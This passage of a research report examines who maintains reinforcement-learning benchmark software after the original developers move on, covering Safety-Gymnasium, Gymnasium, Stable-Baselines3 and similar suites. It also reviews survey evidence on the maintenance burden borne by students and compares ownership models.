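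OpenAI also has a claim to credit. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed making constrained RL the main formal approach to safe exploration and suggested that a system could learn its costs from human judgments. Safe RLHF, which came four years later, is close to what they described.

Work on the software may still have helped. Ji, Pan and Ruiyang Sun contributed to both, and anyone who spends months getting Lagrangian algorithms to work in a simulator learns something about tuning the penalty. Shared code or an acknowledgement of that help would be better evidence than the overlap in names.

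In the introduction to the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues also write that safe RL can make language models less toxic, and both papers they cite for this are the team's own. On PKU-Alignment's GitHub page in July 2026, the team's language-model project, Safe RLHF, had about 1,600 stars (bookmarks from users), compared with 1,100 for OmniSafe and 571 for Safety-Gymnasium.

### Does sharing or maintaining software raise citations?

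Influence is usually concentrated in a few benchmarks and institutions. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Bernard Koch and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that researchers were converging on fewer datasets within most kinds of task, and that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of recorded uses. Simon Ott and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and found that many were never widely used.

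Together, the two studies suggest why a university team might prefer to take over a famous benchmark, though neither is about simulated environments. A new benchmark from a less well-known group will probably be ignored, whereas Safety Gym already had users and citations. Safety-Gymnasium also shows a weakness in studies that trace a benchmark to the institution where it began. OpenAI designed the Goal task, but most people who run it today probably download it from Peking University.

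Most of the evidence that sharing raises citations concerns data. In a study of 85 cancer trials, Heather Piwowar and colleagues (2007) found that trials with public data had 69% more citations than comparable trials without. When Piwowar and Todd Vision (2013) examined over 10,000 gene-expression studies and controlled for more factors, the advantage was 9%. Much of the original gap may have come from other differences, since well-funded groups with good results are more likely both to share their data and to be cited regardless.

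Giovanni Colavizza and colleagues (2024) analysed papers from the publisher PLOS and similar papers from elsewhere. Papers with a preprint had about 20% more citations and papers with shared data about 4% more, but sharing code made no significant difference. Most of that code was probably written for a single analysis, and few other people would have wanted to run it. A benchmark is made for other people to run, so sharing one could have a much larger effect on citations.

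All of these studies compare papers that shared something with papers that did not. To find out whether maintenance affects citations, researchers would have to take software that was equally popular at first, some of which later lost its maintainers, and compare its citations over several years. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium could be two of the cases, once someone had corrected the misattributed references.

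Early signs do not suggest that a team loses much when it stops maintaining a benchmark. Safety-Gymnasium has had no new release on GitHub since August 2023, but its repository grew from 478 stars around September 2025 to 571 in July 2026, a rise of 19%.

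## Surveys and interviews: what maintenance costs students

The workload of the students who maintained Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe is undocumented. The researchers discussed here did not survey or interview them, or ask anyone else about maintaining reinforcement-learning software. Commit counts don't measure it either, because 38 commits could take a month of easy work or a year of hard work. The best available substitute is reports from people who did similar work elsewhere.

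### Few of the surveys reached students

The largest set of numbers comes from Carver, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*. They sent their survey to about 73,000 leaders of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health, and asked them to forward it. About 1,100 people answered. The forwarding makes it impossible to calculate an exact response rate, but it was under 3% even if the two agencies' lists of project leaders overlapped completely. Faculty made up 63% of respondents and no other job title made up more than 6%, so at most about 60 were graduate students. The results are mostly professors' views of research software, including software that their students write.

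*The State of Research Software Development at Paul Scherrer Institute* (Weinold, Gsell and Germann, 2025) reports a survey of staff at a Swiss research centre. It concludes that people on temporary contracts, such as PhD students, do a large share of the software development there, although permanent staff have more experience of it. The survey had only about 55 respondents, and the paper gives no response rate. Nearly 60% of respondents already had a doctorate, so PhD students were a minority of this sample too.

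Students are not especially hard to survey. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) had 868 respondents, including 331 graduate research assistants, but it was about AI tools, not maintenance.

Two older interview studies have more detail about students. *From Personal Tool to Community Resource* (Trainer, Chaihirunkarn and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 39 developers and users of four scientific software projects, three for biologists (Biopython, Bioclipse and Bioconductor) and one simulation tool (NetLogo). *Meanings and Boundaries of Scientific Software Sharing* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2013) draws on 150 hours spent with a bioinformatics team in China and interviews in Mandarin with 15 people, ten of them current students.

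### The parts of the work

One paid NetLogo developer told Trainer and colleagues that making code maintainable and accessible took at least 30% more effort. At that rate, code that takes 10 hours to write for personal use takes 13 hours or more to write for other people. If one other researcher would otherwise have spent 10 hours writing the same code, the extra three hours save researchers time overall, but the person who put them in gets none of that time back. This is one person's estimate of the effort to prepare the code, and it excludes the years of support that may follow.

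Much of that support consists of answering users. *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (2023) covers 24,953 issues from 576 repositories, or about 43 each. In a hand-classified sample, 23% of issues were about errors while running the code and 20% were about unclear instructions. Across all repositories, 67.5% of issues were closed. The OmniSafe team had closed 91% of its 109 issues by February 2025. It handled more issues than average and closed a larger share of them, but these figures don't measure how many hours the work took.

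*How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) reports that owners of repositories released with papers often neglected public comments or took weeks to respond, even when the comments raised real problems. Answering users is therefore voluntary to some extent, and a student with a deadline can stop with little immediate consequence. People who feel responsible may find the work harder to limit. Paid developers of NetLogo and Bioconductor told Trainer and colleagues that questions took up a significant part of their free time.

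Changes in dependencies usually take less work, but they come at awkward times. Biopython connects to many outside tools, and when one of them changes, the fix is often only a few lines, but somebody still has to notice the failure and find its cause. One NetLogo contributor kept two versions of the same extension, for users of the older and newer releases. A maintainer cannot schedule this work around a thesis, because other people decide when the underlying software changes.

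Testing and documentation are easier to postpone, and many developers do. In Carver and colleagues' survey, only 24% of those who answered the question frequently ran regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Of the roughly 100 people who answered a follow-up question, 55% said they wrote user manuals or online help most or all of the time. A NetLogo user whose journals required documentation called part of it "an awful lot of work" and did it only because it was compulsory. But skipping documentation can create work later, because confused users write in.

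The fullest account from a student is in the interviews by Trainer and colleagues. A graduate student had written an extension that connects NetLogo to MATLAB, a program for numerical computing. He documented it extensively and updated the documentation a few times after users e-mailed him. He did little testing because the extension seemed too small to justify more. Whether he fixed a bug depended on how serious it was and how much spare time he had. He declined a user's request for a way to pass whole matrices to MATLAB because a simple loop did the same job. He also said he left out a requested feature (perhaps the same one) because he "wasn't being paid for it". He limited the work sensibly and wasn't overwhelmed by it, but that is much easier to do with a small extension than with a benchmark that has 60 navigation environments.

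### Time taken from the degree

None of these surveys measured how many hours students spend on maintenance. The closest figures cover all software development, and they vary with who answered. At the Paul Scherrer Institute, most respondents spent a quarter of their working time or less on development. *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024) summarises a 2022 international survey in which about half of the 1,324 participants spent more than half their time on development, but 58% of the participants described themselves as professional developers.

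*On credit attribution and research software* (Sciarra, 2026) gives the clearest argument that maintenance harms early careers. Sciarra worked in lattice QCD, a branch of physics that uses supercomputers to simulate the strong nuclear force. Universities have few permanent technical posts in this field, so PhD students and postdocs build and maintain the software their whole group uses. Sciarra argues that this work leaves them less time for their own physics and papers, while it helps the software's users publish more. The essay grew out of a dispute with former colleagues over credit, so Sciarra is not neutral. The mechanism is still plausible, because time spent on tasks such as making code portable doesn't produce new results.

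Students may do some of the maintenance in the evenings and on weekends. Bock, Sutherland and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Research Software Engineers on Scientific Software Development*, looked at when people committed code to 26 projects. In most projects, the research software engineers, who are professionals employed to write software for scientists, tended to keep office hours. Most of the scientists who contributed did not. They may have been fitting the code in after their research, or they may prefer working at night. The study had barely started when these results were reported.

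Researchers get uneven credit for software work. About half of the respondents to Carver and colleagues' survey said that their institution considered software in performance reviews or promotions, but it usually counted for little. Only 21% of the respondents who do research saw opportunities for advancement for people whose main job is software. In an earlier international survey that Carver and colleagues cite, research software engineers whose software contributed to a paper became co-authors in 47% of cases, received only an acknowledgement in 18% and got no mention in 21%.

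These figures are about employees. A doctoral student needs a thesis rather than a promotion, so a lot depends on whether the software counts towards the thesis. Even if building it counts as research, fixing an installation problem two years later almost certainly doesn't.

Supervisors often have no money to pay someone else for this work. In the same US survey, 48% of respondents included the cost of developing new software in their grant proposals, but only 29% included the cost of maintaining it. Participants at a 2024 meeting of NSF-funded investigators also complained about this. According to the meeting's report, *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025), funding for updates is very hard to get, and new tools are often easier to fund because the science is novel.

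### What students gain

Maintenance can teach skills that many young scientists lack. In a 2017 survey of 209 US postdocs, also cited by Carver and colleagues, 54% had received no training in software development. *Results of the analysis of a survey for young scientists* (2026) cites a 2021 study of 334 early-career physicists. Of these, 71% used open-source tools in their work on instruments, and 70% had no training in them. At the Paul Scherrer Institute, fewer than 5% of respondents named workplace learning as the main source of their skills, though Weinold and colleagues seem to use that term for formal courses rather than learning by doing.

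Some maintainers say they learn from the work and enjoy it. A Biopython volunteer who set aside time several days a week to answer questions found helping people satisfying and a good way to learn. Several contributors to the projects that Trainer and colleagues studied joined through Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to add features to open-source projects. Their mentors taught them software engineering and sometimes advised them on careers and job applications. In the Chinese team, junior students sometimes wrote their own version of an existing script for practice.

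Visibility probably helps most outside universities. According to the report of the 2024 meeting, public code on GitHub reduces the credit problem for students who go into industry, but academic recognition remains a challenge. An earlier report on the same NSF programme, *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (2020), includes answers to whether PhD students should do maintenance at all. One answer was "only partially", and listed the benefits as useful skills for jobs outside academia, being better known and a wider network. Another was that maintenance is a good way for new students to learn the code but should not take up much of their time. These are opinions about students rather than students' own accounts. None of these studies followed maintainers into their later careers, so it is hard to tell whether the work got them jobs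 or whether good programmers would have got the jobs anyway.

### When the student leaves

In the 2022 international survey, 53% of respondents worked on software that depended on a single person, and another 26% on software that depended on two. The report of the 2024 NSF meeting warns that much scientific software relies on student teams that may not last beyond graduation. A position paper, *Sustaining Research Software via Research Software Engineers and Professional Associations* (2021), blames short-term funding and the lack of career paths for the high turnover among academic developers, who are often graduate students or postdocs.

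Maintainers sometimes feel obliged to keep fixing software after they leave. One NetLogo developer still fixed bugs in an extension he had written years earlier and no longer used, because a former professor kept reporting them. He called it "kind of a pain". A maintainer who has moved to a company or another university may feel the same obligation, despite having even less reason to respond.

Groups can pass software on if they plan to. In the Chinese team, senior students mentored junior ones day to day, and one of the team's programs, BuildSummary, took ten years to develop, longer than most doctorates. A Chinese computing institute spent over ten years on another program, pFind, and sent developers to work in users' laboratories for a month or two each year. But both groups were still developing software for their own or their partners' research. The Peking University team had moved on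 to language models, so a new student there would have had less reason to take over Safety-Gymnasium.

### How far this applies to a Chinese machine-learning group

The training figures probably apply least, because they describe biologists and physicists who had to learn programming, whereas students in a machine-learning group program all the time. Those students may still have little experience of packaging software or supporting users, which take different skills from getting an experiment to run.

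Sciarra's complaint about lost papers applies only in part to the Peking University students. In lattice QCD, software is a means of getting publishable physics, but these students published papers on the software itself. The Chinese bioinformaticians were in a similar position, because their field recognised software papers as a researcher's main contribution. Huang and colleagues, who reported this, also often heard complaints about people who published a program and never maintained it. One developer received requests for new features after publishing a paper, wrote a new program to provide them and published again. This suggests that users' requests get attention when they can lead to a paper, and that small repairs are neglected in both countries.

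The findings about hierarchy may also carry over. The team that Huang and colleagues studied had a senior professor at the top, then junior faculty, then many graduate students, a structure they describe as typical of research teams in China. In such a group, a supervisor could assign maintenance to a student who would rather do something else, or protect a student from too much of it. There is no evidence of either at Peking University. Huang and colleagues also studied only one bioinformatics team, more than a decade ago, at a centre without its own graduate programme.

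Newer international data may not help much. Donnay (2026) reports in *RSE Survey Data Release* that the latest international survey of people who write research software received over 950 responses from 55 countries, and detailed analyses are still to come. But the survey was available only in English, French, German and Spanish, according to Donnay's call for participants, *2026 International RSE Survey*, so students in China were probably less likely to answer it.

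Some maintenance work may also have become easier since the interviews of 2013 and 2015. By 2025, AI tools were the second most common place for respondents at the Paul Scherrer Institute to look for help, and these tools are good at resolving dependency conflicts. But most of the work on Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe dates from 2022 and 2023, when the tools were much weaker. We would learn more about the burden of maintenance than all of these surveys show if we asked the six people who wrote Safety-Gymnasium's early code how many hours a week they spent on it, and whether any of that time counted towards a degree.

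## Comparison with other handovers of lab software

Besides Safety Gym, OpenAI released and then neglected Gym, its general interface for RL environments, and Baselines, its collection of RL algorithms. Outsiders took over Gym and rebuilt Baselines. Groups in Munich and Toronto responded to Safety Gym by writing their own safety suites. These cases help test the possible reasons for the Peking University team's work: publications, influence, a supply of students and its own need for the software.

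### How a doctoral student came to maintain Gym

OpenAI released Gym in 2016. All tasks that use Gym share one interface, so an algorithm written for one task can run on many others. The Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that now maintains Gym's successor, counted more than 43 million installations in its launch announcement (2022) and called Gym "by far the most used RL library in the world". It also wrote that OpenAI had put few resources into Gym after the release, and that by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it.

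Jordan Terry had a practical reason to care about this, having led the development of PettingZoo, a counterpart of Gym for tasks with several agents. Terry, Black and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in *PettingZoo* (2021). A later conference biography, ODSC's *Gym and the Future of Reinforcement Learning*, describes Terry as a PhD student at the University of Maryland.

On 27 July 2021, Terry announced on GitHub that OpenAI had "made me a maintainer of Gym". The post, *Plans for Future Maintenance of Gym* (jkterry1, 2021), makes clear that OpenAI neither employed nor paid Terry. The foundation later dated the transfer to "early 2021", so Terry may have had access for some months before the announcement.

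Terry promised to fix the installation problems and clear a backlog of pull requests that went back years, but had no time to write new features or fix bugs personally. Contributors would have to explain their changes well enough for Terry to follow them "at 2am when my brain is fried". The handover was also incomplete, since Terry did not have permission to turn on GitHub's discussion feature when a user asked for it.

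The thread soon became an argument about influence. Gym includes wrappers, small functions that adjust what passes between the task and the algorithm, for example by shrinking an image. Terry planned to mark them as deprecated and send users to SuperSuit, a package from the PettingZoo developers, arguing that one set of wrappers for both libraries would be easier to maintain. Tristan Deleu, a Gym contributor, replied with a table of 20 SuperSuit wrappers, most of which Gym already had in some form. He added that SuperSuit required PettingZoo, so people with single-agent tasks would have to install a multi-agent library. Antonin Raffin, a developer of the algorithm library Stable-Baselines3, also objected. When Terry proposed settling the matter privately with other maintainers, Raffin asked to keep it public. Two days after the first post, Terry locked the thread and reversed the change.

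Within days of the announcement, Gym's new maintainer, Terry, was steering users of the field's standard library towards Terry's own related software. The attempt failed because Gym had expert users who were watching. Terry gave technical reasons and may well have believed them, but nothing on record about the Peking University team is as clear a sign of a wish for influence.

### From Gym to Gymnasium

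Terry's group did repair Gym. It fixed the installation, removed obsolete dependencies and built the first full documentation site. It also changed the interface itself, by introducing the separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain why this matters. Many algorithms estimate how much reward an agent can still expect, and update the estimate for a state towards

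$$r+\gamma V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the current step, $\gamma$ is the discount and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. At the end of a terminated episode the algorithm should drop the second term, and at the end of a truncated one it should keep it. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the task has no natural end. Its state is then worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$, but a program that mistakes the time limit for a real ending will use a target of 1 for the last step.

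This was an improvement, but it forced many people to change their code. In Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*, the team thanks users for their patience with "all of these huge changes". Safety-Gymnasium adopted the same two flags, so the volunteers who took over Gym also shaped the Peking University team's replacement for Safety Gym.

On 25 October 2022, the group announced the Farama Foundation and Gymnasium, a fork of Gym. The first version was identical to the latest version of Gym, and users could switch by changing one line. The foundation wanted a neutral long-term owner for the software and permissions that it still lacked on OpenAI's repository. It understood that OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further, so there would be no rival version. A notice in OpenAI's repository, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, now directs users to Gymnasium.

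All the work up to that point was unpaid. The foundation has since attracted donors, and Farama Foundation's *Donations* lists Google, Amazon Web Services, Hugging Face and the programmer John Carmack, but not OpenAI. A company that gives $150,000 or more a year can put its name in an employee's title, as in "Google Maintainer of Gymnasium". Small donors have been scarcer, and a 2024 copy of GitHub's *Become a sponsor to Farama Foundation* shows nine sponsors. The foundation says that donations pay developers, but on its *About* page it still asks for money to fund full-time engineers, so most of the work is probably still voluntary.

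Much of the labour comes from universities. Farama Foundation's *Team* lists 19 people in the core team, 13 of whom are affiliated with universities, at 12 different institutions. Mark Towers, who leads the maintenance of Gymnasium, finished a doctorate at the University of Southampton in 2025. The 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms' *gymnasium* lists 257 commits by Towers and 132 by Terry, so the project has already survived a change of lead maintainer.

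In the last year of that record, 77 accounts made 163 commits. The leading account made about a quarter of them, which gives Gymnasium a score of 0.755 on the measure where Safety-Gymnasium scored about 0.40. But Towers and Andreas Kallinteris of the Technical University of Crete had opened 380 of the project's 713 pull requests. Gymnasium has many occasional contributors but depends heavily on these two, and it would be in trouble if both left at once.

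Academic credit did not come until July 2024, three years after Terry's announcement, when *Gymnasium* first appeared as a preprint with Terry as one of three joint first authors. NeurIPS accepted the paper the following year, and the conference's listing places Terry eleventh of 16 authors (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025).

Releases continued after the paper. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list six in 2025 and another, version 1.3.0, on 22 April 2026. That version replaced pygame with a compatible alternative so that Gymnasium could run on Python 3.14. Pygame also keeps Safety-Gymnasium from supporting Python 3.11. In June 2025 the foundation had moved the last tasks that needed mujoco-py into a separate package because they were holding up support for Python 3.13. Routine maintenance of this kind lapsed at Peking University. Gymnasium issues also closed faster,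 taking a week in the most recent year on record compared with about two months over the project's life.

### Stable-Baselines

Baselines was OpenAI's 2017 collection of RL algorithms. Ashley Hill, Raffin and others continued it as a fork, Stable Baselines, which still ran on TensorFlow 1. They then wrote a new version in PyTorch, Stable-Baselines3. Stable-Baselines3 is roughly to Baselines what OmniSafe is to Safety Starter Agents, except that its developers maintained a fork first. No formal handover from OpenAI appears in the project's account of its history.

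The developers gave a scientific reason for the work, warning in *Stable-Baselines3*, a post on Raffin's website, that "novel algorithms compared to weak baselines lead to inflated estimates" of progress. SafePO's weaker version of PPO-Lag poses the same danger for safe RL. The work also earned them a publication, a paper also titled *Stable-Baselines3* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2021), which described the library in JMLR, the journal that later published OmniSafe. They report that automated tests cover 95% of the code.

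The German Aerospace Center's robotics institute owns the *Stable-Baselines3* repository, and the Helmholtz Association, the research organisation to which the centre belongs, lists the library in its software directory. Such an institute can employ a developer for longer than a doctorate lasts, but its ownership of the repository doesn't prove that it pays anyone to maintain it. The last recorded push was on 2 May 2026, nearly five years after the paper, and Ecosyste.ms counted 13,208 stars. The old fork is in maintenance mode and directs users to the new library.

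The Stable-Baselines3 maintainers also limit the support they offer. Ecosyste.ms records 22 issues labelled "No tech support" and one labelled "Maintainers on vacation". OmniSafe's promise of an answer within three working days is better for users, but a small team can keep up the Stable-Baselines3 policy for much longer.

### New suites from Munich and Toronto

Bullet-Safety-Gym and safe-control-gym are not handovers, because their developers wrote new environments rather than taking over OpenAI's. Both use the free simulator Bullet. Until DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021, it required a paid licence, which was a good reason for a university to use a different simulator.

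When Sven Gronauer retired Bullet-Safety-Gym, which he wrote in Munich, he referred its users to Safety-Gymnasium. That project is now dormant.

The Toronto suite, safe-control-gym, came from Angela Schoellig's robotics laboratory, which created the repository in August 2021. Its researchers wanted to compare learning algorithms with methods from control theory, which calculate safe actions from equations for how a robot moves. Safety Gym was of little help with this, so safe-control-gym supplies the equations and constraints in symbolic form and lets users add disturbances or change a robot's physical properties to test whether a method still works. The copy of the laboratory's README on Ecosyste.ms lists Safety Gym as a related project and cites the laboratory's 2022 paper in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*.

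By one count in Ecosyste.ms, 17 people had made 435 commits, about a third of them by the leading contributor. The project stayed active after its paper, and RepositoryStats dates version 1.0.0 to 21 October 2024, about two years later. The last push in a mid-2025 record was on 6 December 2024, so the suite may have been inactive since. Schoellig's group, now called the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab, now works in both Munich and Toronto, and the first project on its GitHub page is a different simulator, for drones.

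### A rebuild for faster hardware

Mjx-safety-gym is another rebuild of OpenAI's Safety Gym environments. Its entry in PyPI, the Python package index, describes it as an implementation of Safety Gym in MJX, the graphics-processor version of MuJoCo, "for accelerated safe reinforcement learning". The uploader used Python 3.11.13, released in June 2025, so this version is no older than that.

The entry does not identify who made the package. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* also rebuilds part of Safety Gym in MJX, so the package may be the code behind that paper, but the resemblance is not enough to confirm it.

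The entry also gives no reason for starting again after Safety-Gymnasium, but the word "accelerated" strongly suggests that the reason was speed. OpenAI trained its Doggo robot for 100 million steps, which would take about 28 hours at an illustrative 1,000 steps a second and about 17 minutes at 100,000. A graphics processor can get closer to the higher speed by running thousands of copies of a task at once. Safety-Gymnasium's tasks for graphics processors don't include OpenAI's navigation tasks, so anyone who wanted to run those at high speed still had to rebuild them.

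The age of Safety-Gymnasium's dependencies may have been a second reason. Mjx-safety-gym needs Python 3.11 or later, and Safety-Gymnasium does not support 3.11. No version of Python officially works with both packages, which is inconvenient for researchers who want to check that they give the same scores.

### The cases side by side

Dashes in the table mark points that the sources discussed here leave open.

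| Software | Who took over or built it | Position | Funding | Did OpenAI agree? | Publication | Maintained in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, then Gymnasium | Jordan Terry's group, later the Farama Foundation | Terry was a doctoral student; many others are at universities | Volunteers at first, then some donations | Yes, in 2021 | NeurIPS 2025 | Very probably; release in April 2026 |
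| Stable-Baselines3 | Raffin, Hill and others | Repository held by a research institute | – | No handover known | JMLR 2021 | Very probably; push in May 2026 |
| Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe | Peking University team | Probably students, under a professor | Four research grants | No agreement on record | NeurIPS 2023 and JMLR 2024 | Dormant |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Sven Gronauer | Researcher in Munich | – | Not needed; new suite | – | No; archived |
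| safe-control-gym | Schoellig's laboratory | University research group | – | Not needed; new suite | Journal paper, 2022 | Unclear; last known push in December 2024 |
| mjx-safety-gym | – | – | – | No agreement known | – | Unclear; version 0.1.2 dates from mid-2025 or later |

In every case where the developers' work is known, their own need for the software is a plausible motive. Terry had a library modelled on Gym, and the Toronto laboratory needed a test that included equations of motion. These cases support the same explanation for the Peking University team. The developers' need doesn't explain why some projects last and others don't, however, because it can disappear when a group changes its research topic.

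Publication explains less about why groups maintain this software than the Peking University records alone would suggest. That team stopped releasing new versions around the time its papers came out. But Gymnasium's maintainers worked on it for three years before they had a paper about it, Stable-Baselines3's developers have continued for years after theirs, and safe-control-gym reached version 1.0.0 two years after its article. A paper may be enough reason to start a project, but maintainers who continue after it is published must have another.

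The successful and unsuccessful cases also both used student labour. They differed in whether somebody was ready to take over. Towers was already contributing when Terry's role changed, whereas nobody appears to have replaced Borong Zhang at Peking University.

### What goes with lasting maintenance

The two projects with clear signs of activity in 2026 also have by far the most users. The package index recorded about 4.8 million downloads of Gymnasium in a month and 1.07 million of Stable-Baselines3. If a small, fixed share of users are willing to make repairs, a large project will always have contributors. Gymnasium had 81 pull-request authors in a year and nearly 10,000 stars, or about one author for every 120 stars. At that rate, Safety-Gymnasium, with 478 stars in September 2025, would have had about four. The incomplete record for that year lists five pull requests, so its users were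 probably no less willing to contribute than Gymnasium's, but there were very few of them.

However, a large user base did not keep Gym maintained while OpenAI controlled it. Many people submitted fixes, but nobody with permission to accept them did. The formal handover in 2021 solved that problem.

A handover isn't essential, since the Stable-Baselines3 developers simply forked the code and people followed them. This is easier for algorithms than for benchmarks. Two groups can compare results from different algorithm libraries if both libraries are correct, but they may not be measuring the same thing if they use different versions of a task. A formal handover therefore matters more for a benchmark like Safety Gym than for a library like Baselines.

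Having people at several institutions probably helped Gymnasium change its lead maintainer, because its future never depended on one laboratory's interests. But Stable-Baselines3 has also lasted, even though a single institute holds its repository. We cannot judge the effect of paid staff from these cases, since it is unclear how many maintainers of either project are paid.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors, especially because popular software tends to attract donors, institutions and contributors at the same time. Maintenance also makes software more popular, because people choose software that somebody maintains.

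### Who should look after such software?

In its 2022 announcement, the Farama Foundation argued that a neutral nonprofit should own many environments and hold them to common standards, much as the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation do for other software. It warned that if one person or group owns an environment, maintenance stops when that person "quits, burns out or gets hit by a bus", or when the company that owns it fails. It considered forks a poor remedy because researchers need to run the same version to compare results.

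A foundation still has to find people to do the work, and this one finds most of them at universities. It also can't do everything it plans. In 2022 it intended to rewrite all of Gymnasium's built-in environments for graphics processors and similar hardware, but when version 1.0.0 came out two years later, only one of them, a simple pole-balancing task, had its own built-in version for running many copies at once. A foundation with few resources will also tend to favour popular software. This foundation's announcement listed several projects it had already adopted, and none was a safe RL suite.

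An AI lab has far more money than a foundation, and its staff wrote the code. OpenAI hoped in 2019 that Safety Gym would help set safety standards, so it is fair to expect the company to keep the software running. Raffin welcomed the 2021 news about Gym but wished OpenAI had acted earlier. But OpenAI lost interest in Gym, Baselines and Safety Gym within a few years, and there is little reason to think a company will maintain research software it no longer uses. A lab that controls a safety benchmark may also have an interest in how its systems score on it.

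Even so, a lab that wants to stop maintaining its software could give somebody else access or name a successor with almost no effort. OpenAI did this for Gym. For Safety Gym, it published only a notice that no updates were expected, and the Peking University team had to persuade users to switch without OpenAI's help.

The case for university teams rests on their expertise. They run the benchmarks every week, so they notice the faults, and they know which new tasks would be useful. Schoellig's laboratory would probably not have thought of symbolic equations if it had not worked on control theory. Universities can also justify the initial work as research, whereas a foundation that depends on donations may struggle to pay for it. However, students graduate, grants end and professors take up new subjects, and the survey evidence suggests that academic employers give little credit for repairs.

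It would probably be best for university researchers to write and improve the software while a foundation owns the repository and the right to publish releases. If the researchers leave, the foundation can give a new maintainer access without a fork or a rewrite. Farama already works roughly like this. Safety-Gymnasium would be a reasonable candidate for this arrangement because it uses Gymnasium's interface, though the foundation would still need to find someone willing to maintain it.

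### The takeovers that nobody hears about

Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 are easy to study because they succeeded, and so have papers, release notes and thousands of users. Someone who forked an abandoned benchmark, fixed two bugs and gave up would leave almost nothing to find. Counting forks doesn't help much in finding these attempts, since most of Gymnasium's 1,098 forks on GitHub, for example, are probably copies made to change a few lines. Any list of known takeovers will therefore make takeovers look easier and longer-lasting than they usually are.

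The 2021 thread about Gym may include one of these failures. Lycon, a small library for resizing images, had lost its maintainer, and Terry wanted Gym to use it in place of a larger library that was hard to install. Terry had already created a fork called Lycon2 under the username jkterry1 and was asking for "someone qualified and willing" to maintain it. Nobody in the thread volunteered. Lycon2 is not among Gymnasium's core dependencies in the 2025 record, but that list would omit it if it were an optional extra.

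A fairer study would list every RL environment that lost its maintainer in a given year, then check whether anyone tried to revive each one. The list would include Safety Gym, Gym and DeepMind's gridworlds, along with many benchmarks whose users moved on.
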